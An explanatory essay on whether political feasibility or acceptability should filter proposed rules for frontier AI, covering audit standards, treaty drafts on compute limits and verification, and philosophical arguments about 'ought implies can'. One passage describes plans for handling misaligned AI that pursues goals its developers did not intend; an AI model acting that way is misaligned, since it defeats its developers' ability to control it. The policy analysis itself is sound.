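# Whether feasibility or general acceptability should filter proposed rules for governing frontier AI

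## What it means to filter proposed AI rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. Governments, academics and the companies themselves have proposed many rules for these systems, some voluntary and some legally binding. The companies, or the states they work in, would refuse some of the more demanding rules today, and people who propose rules disagree about what to do in that case. Some replace the proposal with one that can pass. Others keep it because they think it is morally necessary, and point to international rules that states refused at first and accepted later.

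Filtering proposed AI rules means dropping those that fail a test. The test might be political feasibility, which is how likely a rule is to be adopted and to last, given what the relevant people and bodies can and will do. It might also be general acceptability, which is whether everyone the rule affects could agree to it.

### The strict rule and the mild rule

In 2023, two writers on AI governance illustrated the problem with a company that has to choose between two safety standards, referred to here as the strict rule and the mild rule. Under the strict rule, an outside organisation audits the company intensively every quarter, and the company may not carry out a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) above a certain size unless it can show strong evidence of safety. Under the mild rule, the company audits itself, with considerable freedom in how it does so, and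 reports to an outside organisation if it finds something dangerous. Its own audit team decides what counts as dangerous.

Other things being equal, companies prefer restrictions that cost them less, so the milder rule is more likely to be adopted, but it would also reduce risk less. The writers called this the usefulness-feasibility trade-off. They defined feasibility as the likelihood that someone implements the proposal, and usefulness as the expected reduction in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) if someone does. A rule that nobody will adopt can therefore still score very high on usefulness, and anyone who wants a single ranking has to combine the two scores, for instance by multiplying them.

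Strict rules are not always useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on mandatory disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, describes schemes that fail to remedy the risk they target or that conflict with other social goals. The strict rule's high score is justified only if the auditors can tell a dangerous training run from a safe one.

The writers had in mind standards that companies adopt voluntarily. One reader objected that legislation is different, because legislators have little reason to care how hard a standard is to meet and more reason to care how it sounds to the public. Another replied that legislation involves the same trade-off: a statute is more useful because it binds every company, but legislators are busy with other things and can turn a good bill into a bad one. The reply seems right, but the companies' dislike of a rule is only one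 of several pressures on a legislature, so a legislature can pass a rule that no company would have chosen.

The trade-off has exceptions. Good cybersecurity reduces risk, and even a purely self-interested company has reason to pay for it. A clear argument that a rule works can also make companies more willing to accept it, since many of their leaders say they worry about catastrophe. But an executive who mainly fears misuse by terrorists may see little point in a rule against accidents. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) defends a larger class of exceptions, arguing that some policies would reduce risk without much effect on innovation. It recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently later. The strict rule is probably not one of these exceptions, because it works by delaying training runs.

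The 2023 writers also warned that proposals that are easy to adopt and do little may amount to safety-washing, a mere show of caution. If several agencies, foundations and consulting firms each publish a standard, companies will tend to pick the least restrictive one. A weak standard can also crowd out a strong one, because once a company has signed up to something modest, it faces less pressure and its critics have less political will to push for something tougher. The writers reasoned here from incentives and gave no case in which crowding out had happened. A weak standard could also make a strong one easier to adopt, since a company that already employs auditors under a mild rule has less to set up when a stricter one arrives.

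### Four things that "unrealistic" can mean

A critic who calls the strict rule unrealistic might be denying any of the following:

- Technical possibility: someone could carry the rule out with the knowledge, tools and trained people that exist.
- Chance of adoption now: a legislature, an agency or a group of companies is reasonably likely to put the rule into force under present conditions.
- Actual acceptance: the companies and states concerned would in fact agree to it.
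- Reasonable acceptability: everyone affected could agree to it, or could not reasonably reject it, whatever they now say.

The strict rule may not be technically possible. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, examined five American proposals, ranging from OpenAI's account of its own practices to a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Four of the five rest on the assumption that there are outside auditors with the capacity and access to audit frontier systems. The mild rule needs only the company's own staff. But a rule that is impossible now may become possible later. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, separates what physical law and resources allow from what is possible given the knowledge of the time. His example is space flight, which the laws of nature permitted in 1900 but nobody yet knew how to achieve.

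The strict rule requires strong evidence of safety, which perhaps nobody can yet supply for the most powerful systems. If so, the rule would still be workable, because auditors could reject every large training run, but it would amount to a ban on those runs.

A company may accept a rule that the legislature does not adopt. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked in 2026 for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government power to block the release of dangerous models. His proposal is much stronger than the mild rule but weaker than the strict one, because the power would not cover training. A leading company would therefore accept much of what the strict rule demands. Congress has not enacted these measures. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, lists bipartisan bills for independent audits, evaluation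 before release and powers to shut systems down, none of which had become law by late November 2026. A legislature can also impose a rule that companies have lobbied against.

A rule that companies and states accept may still be unacceptable to other people it affects. A company might sign the mild rule, but the people who would suffer from an accident never agreed to let that company define "dangerous", and they have at least a plausible complaint. The strict rule may not be acceptable to everyone either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later, and people in that position could object to a rule that delays medical advances. Their objection differs in kind from a company's worry about losing its lead to a rival, though both would appear in practice as a refusal.

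People arguing for a policy seldom keep these tests separate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, given in the same sentence, are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. All three bear on whether a pause would be desirable. Only the first has much to do with feasibility, and only if one assumes that those states would not pause.

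### Filters and weights

In *Political Feasibility*, the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith test feasibility both as a yes-or-no question and as a matter of degree. In the wording Hamlin quotes, an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome only if doing so breaks no hard constraint, a limit that nobody can breach in any circumstances. Feasibility by degree depends on soft constraints, which can be stronger or weaker and vary from case to case. One outcome is more feasible than another if, given those constraints, an agent who tried to bring it about would be more likely to succeed.

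An organisation that uses feasibility as a filter drops any proposal that fails the test, however useful it would have been. It could instead use feasibility as a weight, keeping every proposal on the list and considering its prospects alongside its usefulness and other factors. The difference is largest near the cutoff. Suppose the organisation considers only rules with at least a 10 per cent chance of adoption. It will discard a strict rule with a 9 per cent chance and study another with an 11 per cent chance, even if the strict rule would prevent far more harm and nobody can estimate such chances to within two percentage points.

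A hard constraint justifies a filter, since there is no sense in planning for what cannot happen, but people misjudge which constraints are hard. Southwood observes in *The feasibility issue* that people usually stop considering a proposal altogether once they judge it infeasible, and he names several ways that judgement can go wrong. People mistake the unlikely for the infeasible, call a proposal infeasible because they think it wrong, or confuse it with a similar proposal. For example, someone might decide that a carbon-neutral economy is infeasible because it could not be achieved without higher petrol prices. Someone could make the same mistake about audits by starting from the premise that no company would let an outsider halt its training runs and concluding that no company would let an outsider in at all. That conclusion is false, because six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors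 by the end of 2026.

For several years, Amodei writes, Anthropic and many other safety advocates confined themselves mostly to measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, which were not enough but "felt like all that was possible". He gives two reasons for this filter. Stronger rules seemed unlikely to be adopted, and nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so detailed legislation might have missed them. On his account, both reasons had weakened by 2026. Koonin, in a paper on AI regulation for the Hoover Institution, sets a much more durable filter. He classes the difficulty of verification, the self-interest of those involved and the benefits of AI as hard constraints on any system of governance. The difficulty of verification may be a hard constraint, at least for now. Self-interest looks more like a soft constraint in Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's sense, since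 what a company or a state sees as its interest can change.

### Where in the process a filter might apply

For Southwood, whether someone can properly set a proposal aside depends on who is judging it and for what task. A journal editor may sensibly decide not to send a paper to a reviewer who never finishes on time. The reviewer is in a different position if he turns the paper down for that reason, even if he is right about himself. Likewise, a legislative aide can plan around a company's refusal to accept a rule, but the head of that company cannot so easily cite the refusal as a reason against the rule.

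The case for a filter is weakest in research. Studying the strict rule takes few resources and commits nobody to it, and the work may change the answer to the technical question. Hamlin gives the example of a disease that has no vaccine, where the wish to eradicate the disease is a reason to fund the search for one. The 2023 writers suspected that researchers were filtering too early. They reported that people tended to respond to ambitious ideas by saying the companies would never agree, even though such ideas might prove valuable if an accident or a clearer argument changed opinion. They admitted that they might have seen an unrepresentative set of proposals.

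Public advocates have more to lose, because their money and credibility are limited and a demand can drive away allies. But part of their work is to change what companies and governments will accept, so it is reasonable for them to count current refusal against a proposed rule, but refusal is a poor reason to filter the rule out.

Drafters should filter proposed rules for technical possibility. A clause that requires audits nobody can perform will either go unenforced or stop all the activity it covers. Drafters can, however, help make a rule possible later. In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate who may audit AI systems but, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, do not require developers to commission audits. If an auditing profession develops under those laws, a later legislature could require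 audits.

During negotiation, a party that objects to a proposed rule can decline to sign, so actual acceptance filters proposals whether or not anyone has chosen to use it. A negotiator who has already removed every rule the other side might refuse loses the chance to learn which refusals would have been firm.

### Whose agreement counts in December 2026

Only a few companies matter for most frontier rules. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. Both signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes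 no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The accord therefore falls between the two rules in the running example, since it involves an outsider, as the strict rule does, but includes no power to stop training.

The United States matters because those companies are American. Its binding rules have so far come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while public bodies verify their claims. That puts the law fairly close to the mild rule. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and according to Tam, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028.

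China matters because it is the main rival, and each party's refusal gives the others a reason to refuse. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that companies hesitate to hold back their models because they fear competitors, and that President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he fears China. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposal to slow down as a "Cold War playbook".

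How much one refusal matters depends on the rule. A single company can adopt the mild rule on its own, and it can also admit outside evaluators on its own, as Anthropic has done. Amodei expects that limits on the pace of development will need the other companies in democratic countries, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He expects a global arrangement to need authoritarian governments too. The strict rule could begin in one country, but if it held up American training runs for long, Chinese developers could catch up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require China's agreement. He still wants AI research and development to pause as soon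 as possible, without the United States waiting for that agreement, partly to show China that the offer is serious. He wants a hard attempt to negotiate an international slowdown to follow.

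## How AI governance writers argue about rules that would be refused

Writers on AI governance take three main approaches to rules that are likely to be refused. Some propose only what they think can pass soon. Others argue for the rule they believe safety requires, usually a ban on developing superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A third group keeps a strict rule but changes its terms, for instance by adding a time limit, in the hope that states will accept it. Most of the argument concerns international agreements, because a limit in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue.

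### Proposing what can pass

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (2025), Leicht argues that states will rarely build serious institutions for AI before very powerful systems arrive. He writes that many AI safety advocates treat international governance as a design problem, as though researchers could find an arrangement that would suit every major power. He thinks no such arrangement exists now. The United States can regulate its own companies at will, so it has little to gain from a treaty. China could not lead one, because smaller countries would fear losing access to American chips and models for following it. The smaller countries could not lead one either, because they have little leverage and the great powers might suspect them of trying to catch up.

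Leicht argues that governments were not paying attention to AI. When an American plan sorted the world into three tiers of access to advanced chips, he saw little sign of governments bargaining hard over their tier, as he thinks they would have if they had grasped AI's importance. This is evidence only about 2025, and Leicht himself expects attention to grow. He doubts that the growth would help an early treaty, because each time a government changes its mind about AI, its leaders will reopen whatever their officials have agreed. The European Union's AI Act began as technical legislation about consumer markets and nearly failed once heads of government came to see AI as a matter of economic strategy. But the EU did pass the Act, so the example shows only that early agreements may need revising, and Leicht's argument requires more than that.

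He expects agreements to follow events, such as a major AI-assisted cyberattack, or an arms race that becomes too expensive, as the naval race did before the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Leaders would write these agreements in a hurry at emergency summits, so he argues that researchers should prepare short texts now and keep them "in the drawer". Each text should deal with one risk, use the language of an existing policy field and still work if governments adopt only part of it. His model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and won the support of China and Russia, though he admits that it did not last.

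Leicht's advice assumes that a crisis large enough to change governments' incentives will also leave them time to act. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject this assumption in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, and their report includes the full text of a draft treaty. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. They add that once a dangerous system exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, and by then chips will have spread further. Leicht also calls crisis diplomacy dangerous, and compares it with the Versailles settlement after the First World War, when leaders sidelined their experts. His remedy is preparation, but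 a draft that governments have not adopted does nothing about chips that companies have already sold.

Chatham House, a foreign affairs institute in London, also expects lasting international rules to emerge only from a crisis. It argues that Washington has no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could do so by domestic law, and that Beijing cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its training processes or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Leicht makes both points in very similar terms, and Chatham House cites him on another matter, so the two accounts should probably count as one argument.

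According to Chatham House, the EU allocated €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. Regulators have so little computing power and so few experts that they would struggle to enforce a strict rule even if states agreed to one. But governments set regulators' budgets, and a government that wanted strict rules could presumably pay for more inspectors.

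In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) distinguishes rules on using AI, for example in hiring or medical diagnosis, from rules on developing more capable systems. Countries can and do regulate use within their borders, but development is global, and he thinks the constraints he calls hard (verification, self-interest and the benefits of AI) make any comprehensive limit on it futile. He also thinks a treaty would hold back the developers he trusts more, because outsiders could see whether open democracies complied, while authoritarian states could cheat unseen. He doubts that public hostility to AI could sustain a limit, arguing that people are hostile to particular uses of AI and to its demand for energy, and that few of them want the United States to give up its lead in development.

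Koonin instead offers a list of measures he calls achievable. Frontier companies would keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, which a government body could examine in confidence. Governments would protect infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks and fund research into how models work internally. They would also seek narrow agreements, for instance on AI-assisted design of biological weapons. The template is synthetic DNA screening, in which suppliers check each order against a database of dangerous sequences. Koonin does not estimate the chance that any government will adopt the list, and the binding rules for companies may be hard to pass. He reports that President Trump withdrew an ambitious draft order on testing and in June 2026 issued a voluntary one that rules out mandatory licensing. Koonin also hopes that research on models' inner workings will make verification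 easier, which is in tension with his description of verification as a hard constraint.

Winter and Bullock write that strict measures such as a treaty against frontier development or a halt to building data centres have "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future" in the United States or Europe. They oppose these measures on the merits, however, not because they are infeasible, and they invite readers who favour them to keep advocating them while also supporting milder rules. The milder rules would give governments information and expertise through company reports, whistleblower protection, better hiring and a stronger federal body for testing models. The burden on companies can be very light. Winter and Bullock estimate that under a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months.

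They answer objections from several directions:

- Governments with more capacity to regulate may regulate too soon. Winter and Bullock reply that elected bodies should supervise the agencies, and that powers to gather information do not lend themselves to abuse.
- Flexible rules written by agencies weaken democratic control. They accept that there is a tension, but think an unprepared government is more likely to end up taking drastic and undemocratic measures.
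- A government may use its new capacity to entrench itself. They take this seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers off their list.
- Private regulators could do the job. They point out that the leading proposals for private regulation still need a public office to license the regulators.

People who want strict rules object that the plan does too little. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the essay, accepts that they will think this but replies that the plan would still improve on the status quo. The reply holds only if mild rules do not prevent strict ones later. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist, and they treat this as a reason to avoid strict rules now. The same difficulty could keep a mild rule in place after the case for a strict one had become clear. Reporting rules may be an exception, since the reports could provide evidence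 for stricter rules.

Congress struggles to pass even mild rules. Winter and Bullock note that it enacted only 27 bills in 2023, and that people have treated a bipartisan bill for a federal evaluation programme as a gesture with no serious chance of passing. They base their claim to political realism mostly on laws that California, New York and the EU have already adopted.

### Keeping what is needed

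Advocates of a ban start from what they think would prevent a catastrophe and treat present refusal as something to overcome. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, made the case in *Persuasion* in 2026. He argues that companies are trying to build systems that are more capable than people and can act without them, while research on controlling such systems lags far behind. Even if one scientist solved the problem, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without the solution. He concludes that only an international prohibition would work. Under his proposal, the United States would start with a ban at home, and the countries that joined would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter those that did not.

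Miotti concedes that Washington has little appetite for cooperation and that relations with China are tense, but replies that people said the same about limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. He also cites a coalition of more than 150 British and Canadian legislators, and supporters from both sides of American politics, including former national security adviser Susan Rice and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. This shows that support for a ban is broad, but it is weak evidence that governments would adopt one, and the Americans he names had all left office. Some advocates add that demanding a ban widens the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme (the Overton window).

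A reply in *Persuasion* calls such proposals "both unrealistic and ineffectual", but it mostly argues that the danger is imaginary. It describes intelligence as a collection of skills that nobody can measure on one scale, and argues that programs that write programs are an old idea and that self-improvement always levels off eventually. It also argues that holding AI back might lead to deaths, because AI could help prevent pandemics or asteroid strikes.

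These points bear more on whether a ban would be useful than on whether it is feasible, because if the danger is imaginary, a ban would be a mistake even if every state would sign it. Some of the points are weak. Self-improvement, for example, could level off far above human ability. The point about benefits is better, but it depends on what the ban covers, since researchers could still design vaccines with existing tools if only superintelligence were banned. The writer also wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. This is close to the strict rule in the running example, so the two sides may agree more on domestic regulation than their language suggests.

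Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a ban on building superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that no state would reject one if its leaders understood that superintelligence would kill them too. They give the example of North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons but has not used them because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. If one leader remained unconvinced, they write, the major powers could announce that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival, and they might have to back this with force.

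Yudkowsky and Soares allow an exception for a state that saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, which might be reckless enough to try building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make leaders stop. These probabilities are close, so much depends on how leaders respond to odds of that size. A leader who expects rivals to build superintelligence anyway removes little of the danger by holding back, and gives up the possible gain. At such odds, states would need to agree about the risk, and each would also need to believe that the others would stop.

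Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this difficulty because they think disaster is close to certain. Their forecast that states would accept a ban therefore depends on leaders coming to share that view. This is a lot to require, since many of the experts Scher and colleagues cite put the chance of extinction nearer 10 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that leaders may not be persuaded.

Critics of a treaty also ask what its terms would be. Some advocates reply that states usually agree on a goal first and settle the details in negotiation. They contrast the talks on a pandemic agreement, which began in 2021, with the series of treaties on nuclear weapons. In the pandemic talks, governments had no clear common aim and made few firm commitments. The nuclear powers all wanted to avoid nuclear war, and though they disagreed about almost everything else, they kept agreeing on partial measures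 to prevent it. The comparison supports the advocates only if the United States and China come to share the aim of preventing superintelligence, which so far they do not.

Advocates respond to the objection that China will never agree by saying that nobody knows. Governments discover each other's firm limits by negotiating, and a state may accept a clause it dislikes in return for a concession elsewhere. This is a fair answer to "never", but it gives no reason to expect agreement. Xi Jinping's dismissal of Amodei's milder proposal to slow down is some evidence that China would not agree, although a public remark is not the same as a refusal in negotiations.

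### Setting political will aside

Scher and colleagues treat political will and technical means as separate problems. They say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but that the agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if states put it into force today. Assuming the will exists lets them ask what inspectors would have to do.

Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations. States would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which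 together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways for the chips to report their own use.

An H100 running at half its top speed performs around 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or twice that with less precise numbers, so 16 of them would take roughly two to four years to reach the ceiling. Finishing much sooner in secret would take many more chips, which are harder to hide. But Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall at the same rate, to less than one H100 after three years.

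For this reason the draft also prohibits research that would improve the algorithms. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about doing it. They expect to verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That is still a lot of people to monitor, and new ideas are harder to detect than data centres.

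Koonin argues that inspectors would have nothing useful to look at. He says a data centre training a language model looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather. Anyone with a credit card can rent the computers, and people can copy a finished model in seconds. Miotti points to the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The data centres behind powerful AI use as much electricity as a small city, and the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with free satellite images.

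Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is computing, so verification needs inspectors or monitoring equipment inside. Rented computers are a less serious problem than Koonin suggests, because the company that rents them out can tell how much each customer uses. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals that would make cloud companies identify their customers and report heavy use. They rank customs and financial records as the most feasible means of verification, followed by remote sensing, inspections and mechanisms built into the chips. Koonin is right about copying, and Scher and colleagues give a related reason for stopping early, which is that limits on training are no longer enough once a dangerous model exists.

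Verification also depends on access, which only governments can grant. Leicht accepts that researchers have made progress on the technology but doubts that suspicious rivals would trust the results. The MIRI draft partly addresses the Chinese concern that Chatham House describes, since it gives other countries no access to a model unless the owner agrees. It would still put foreign inspectors inside Chinese data centres. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. As a safeguard, the draft lets both countries check compliance with their own intelligence services.

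A limit on large training runs therefore seems verifiable with present methods if both governments admit inspectors, but this will get harder as chips spread and algorithms improve. It is more doubtful that the ban on research could be verified.

### Changing the terms

A state might refuse a strict rule because it rejects the rule's aim or because it dislikes particular terms. Writers who try to make strict rules acceptable assume the second reason applies. If they are right, a state that would refuse a permanent ban might accept one that applied only under certain conditions, took effect in stages or allowed members to leave.

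Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computation would have to admit auditors, and public AI safety institutes would test the model periodically during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Governments that disagree about the danger of AI could both sign, because one that thinks AI is safe would expect no pause, while one that thinks it is dangerous would expect the treaty to require one. They would still have to agree on who judges the risk.

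Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot yet show that a system is safe, yet their treaty requires the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk. The treaty could therefore amount to a ban, like the strict rule, and governments that had expected no pause would feel misled. Scholefield and colleagues would let developers offer other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level, but the methods for making such a case are also at an early stage. Proposals also disagree on which models to cover. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, while the Biden administration's reporting requirement began at 10²⁶.

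Some of the researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues review think any treaty is out of reach for now and prefer voluntary standards and declarations, which might prepare the way for one. Scholefield and colleagues reply that the risks are severe and cross borders, which is a reason to want a treaty but does not make one more likely. The measures they think governments could take sooner, such as security audits and mandatory incident reports, are a better answer. They suggest that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, which incident reports would supply.

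Scher and colleagues describe how their proposed agreement might arrive in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then make confidential yearly disclosures about their most important systems, excluding weights and algorithms, and warn each other of very large training runs. The two countries would negotiate the ban and test ways of verifying it only after these steps. Scher and colleagues present this as a hypothetical scenario and don't recommend it as a plan, though they think a staged approach resembles how past arms control developed.

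The stages fit poorly with the accompanying argument against delay. If better algorithms and more widely held chips make a ban harder to verify each year, then a ban that follows years of declarations and disclosures will be harder to verify than one adopted now. The early stages might also satisfy the demand for action and make the later ones less likely. On the other hand, if no government will sign a ban this year, starting with the early stages doesn't delay it, and the two governments could use the time to learn how to inspect each other.

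The MIRI agreement would be hard to leave. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still use sabotage or military force if it tried to build superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends much easier terms. His limit on training would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse. Any member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

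Finke argues that governments will probably change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, so they will hesitate to join an agreement they cannot leave, and may break it if they do join. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement acquired the chips and started building, members would have time to respond. Four months is fairly short for a treaty but not unusual, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the political scientists Koremenos and Nau analysed. Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

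Easier terms have drawbacks. Finke notes that developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the five years preparing to resume at speed. A government that wanted to resume could also reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. He suggests that the consent of some members might be enough to move to the next phase, which would make obstruction harder but might put off governments without a deciding vote. Scher and colleagues say that a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially but might also be too short. They prefer a long halt that leaders can end early, so their draft keeps the restrictions in place by default if members disagree.

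Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, and that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His analysis is therefore more informative about how states that are willing to sign could settle the terms than about whether unwilling states would accept them.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans for dealing with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, by how much political will each requires. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and would allow about ten years of safety work while AI advanced slowly. Plan B needs the American government to secure one to three years for that work. Plan C relies on the leading company to spend a lead of two to nine months on safety. Under Plan D, almost nobody in authority is interested, and a small team inside a company does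 what it can with limited computing power. Sorting plans this way keeps an unpopular plan on the list in case the political will for it develops. Researchers must still divide their time among the plans, and how much Plan A deserves depends on how likely strong cooperation is and how much of the work would also be useful under the other plans.

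## When unwillingness makes a rule infeasible

Greenblatt's plans differ in how much political will they need, and political will is largely people's readiness to do things they could already do. A company might be able to follow the strict rule and still refuse. Critics would call the rule infeasible for that reason, but philosophers disagree about whether they would be right. Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If refusal is a kind of inability, then under this principle a company could escape a duty to follow the strict rule by being stubborn enough.

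### Why "they won't" does not mean "they can't"

In *Utopophobia*, his word for an unreasonable fear of utopian ideas, the philosopher David Estlund (2014) accepts for the sake of argument that "ought implies can", but denies that this principle helps the critics. He writes that he will almost certainly never dance like a chicken while giving a lecture. But the dance is easy, and it gets no harder as the chance of his doing it falls. When people call an act impossible, they may mean that someone is unable to do it, or only that there is no chance that the person will. Under the principle, only inability cancels a duty. A theory of justice can therefore be true even if it sets standards that no society will ever meet.

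A critic might reply that some people cannot bring themselves to act. *Replies to critics* (Estlund 2020) gives the example of Messy Bill, who is too lazy to bring himself to take his rubbish to the kerb. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, and he would succeed if he tried and did not give up too soon. Estlund concludes that Bill is able to take the rubbish out, and that he wrongs his neighbours by leaving it in his yard.

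Estlund argues that Bill's excuse would fail even if laziness were part of human nature and nobody could bring themselves to do what is required. He imagines a line of people behind Bill, starting with Nina and Kim, who all give the same excuse. Nina's excuse is no better than Bill's, so it fails too, and the same holds for everyone after her, even if the line contains every human being. Estlund concludes that people can have a duty to be less selfish even if a large dose of selfishness is part of human nature.

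A company that refuses outside audits because they are a nuisance is in Bill's position, and its case is no stronger if every other company would refuse too. But the people in line behind Bill don't strengthen his excuse only because he can take out his rubbish whatever Nina does with hers. A developer that holds back a training run may achieve less if its rivals go ahead with theirs. The argument therefore rebuts the excuse that everyone is selfish, but not the objection that stopping alone would be pointless.

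Estlund also accepts that a theory is false if it requires more strain or sacrifice than morality does. He calls such a theory harsh, but he does not say how much is too much. A company could argue that the strict rule is harsh because it would put the company out of business. The company would then have to show what it would lose under the rule and why it should not have to bear that loss. Its refusal to follow the rule would not be evidence of either.

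The argument covers principles, not practical proposals. In his 2020 replies, Estlund writes that a proposal is inappropriate unless the conditions that would make it worthwhile are likely to hold, and often one of those conditions is that people will comply. "Developers ought not to train systems that they cannot show to be safe" is a principle, and it may be true even if no developer will ever meet it. A bill containing the strict rule is a proposal, so the likely behaviour of companies and legislators counts against it. Estlund warns that pursuing a standard nobody will meet can be wasteful or even disastrous.

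He also distinguishes doing something from getting someone else to do it. Suppose a school requires a teenager to arrive on time. His parents cannot get him there on time, because he will spend too long in front of the mirror whatever they do, but he could easily get there on time himself. Similarly, campaigners may be unable to make a company accept auditors even though the company could let them in tomorrow.

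### Rival accounts of feasibility

Estlund's test of ability is whether someone would succeed if they tried and didn't give up too soon. Southwood describes a case that seems to count against such tests, in which the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot even try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. Phelps would succeed if he tried, so the test implies that he can save the drowning person, which many people find hard to believe. Estlund allows exceptions for phobias and addictions. But a commercial preference looks much more like Bill's laziness than like a phobia, so on Estlund's test a company that refuses the strict rule could nearly always follow it. Even if the company could not produce strong evidence of safety, it could comply by not starting the training run.

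It is less clear what it means for a company to try. A chief executive might order a pause and then be replaced by someone who reverses it. Southwood points out that even if every member of a group could do their part, they might not be able to work together as the group's action requires. A company's directors, investors and staff may each be free to support a pause, but there may be no way to get them all to do so.

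Stemplowska (2020) argues in *The incentives account of feasibility* that Estlund's test is too permissive. Put simply, she holds that an action is feasible if some conceivable incentive would make the agent likely to perform it successfully, even if nobody is in a position to offer that incentive. Most companies would probably accept the strict rule for enough money, or in return for a guarantee that their rivals would face it too, so on her account they can follow it.

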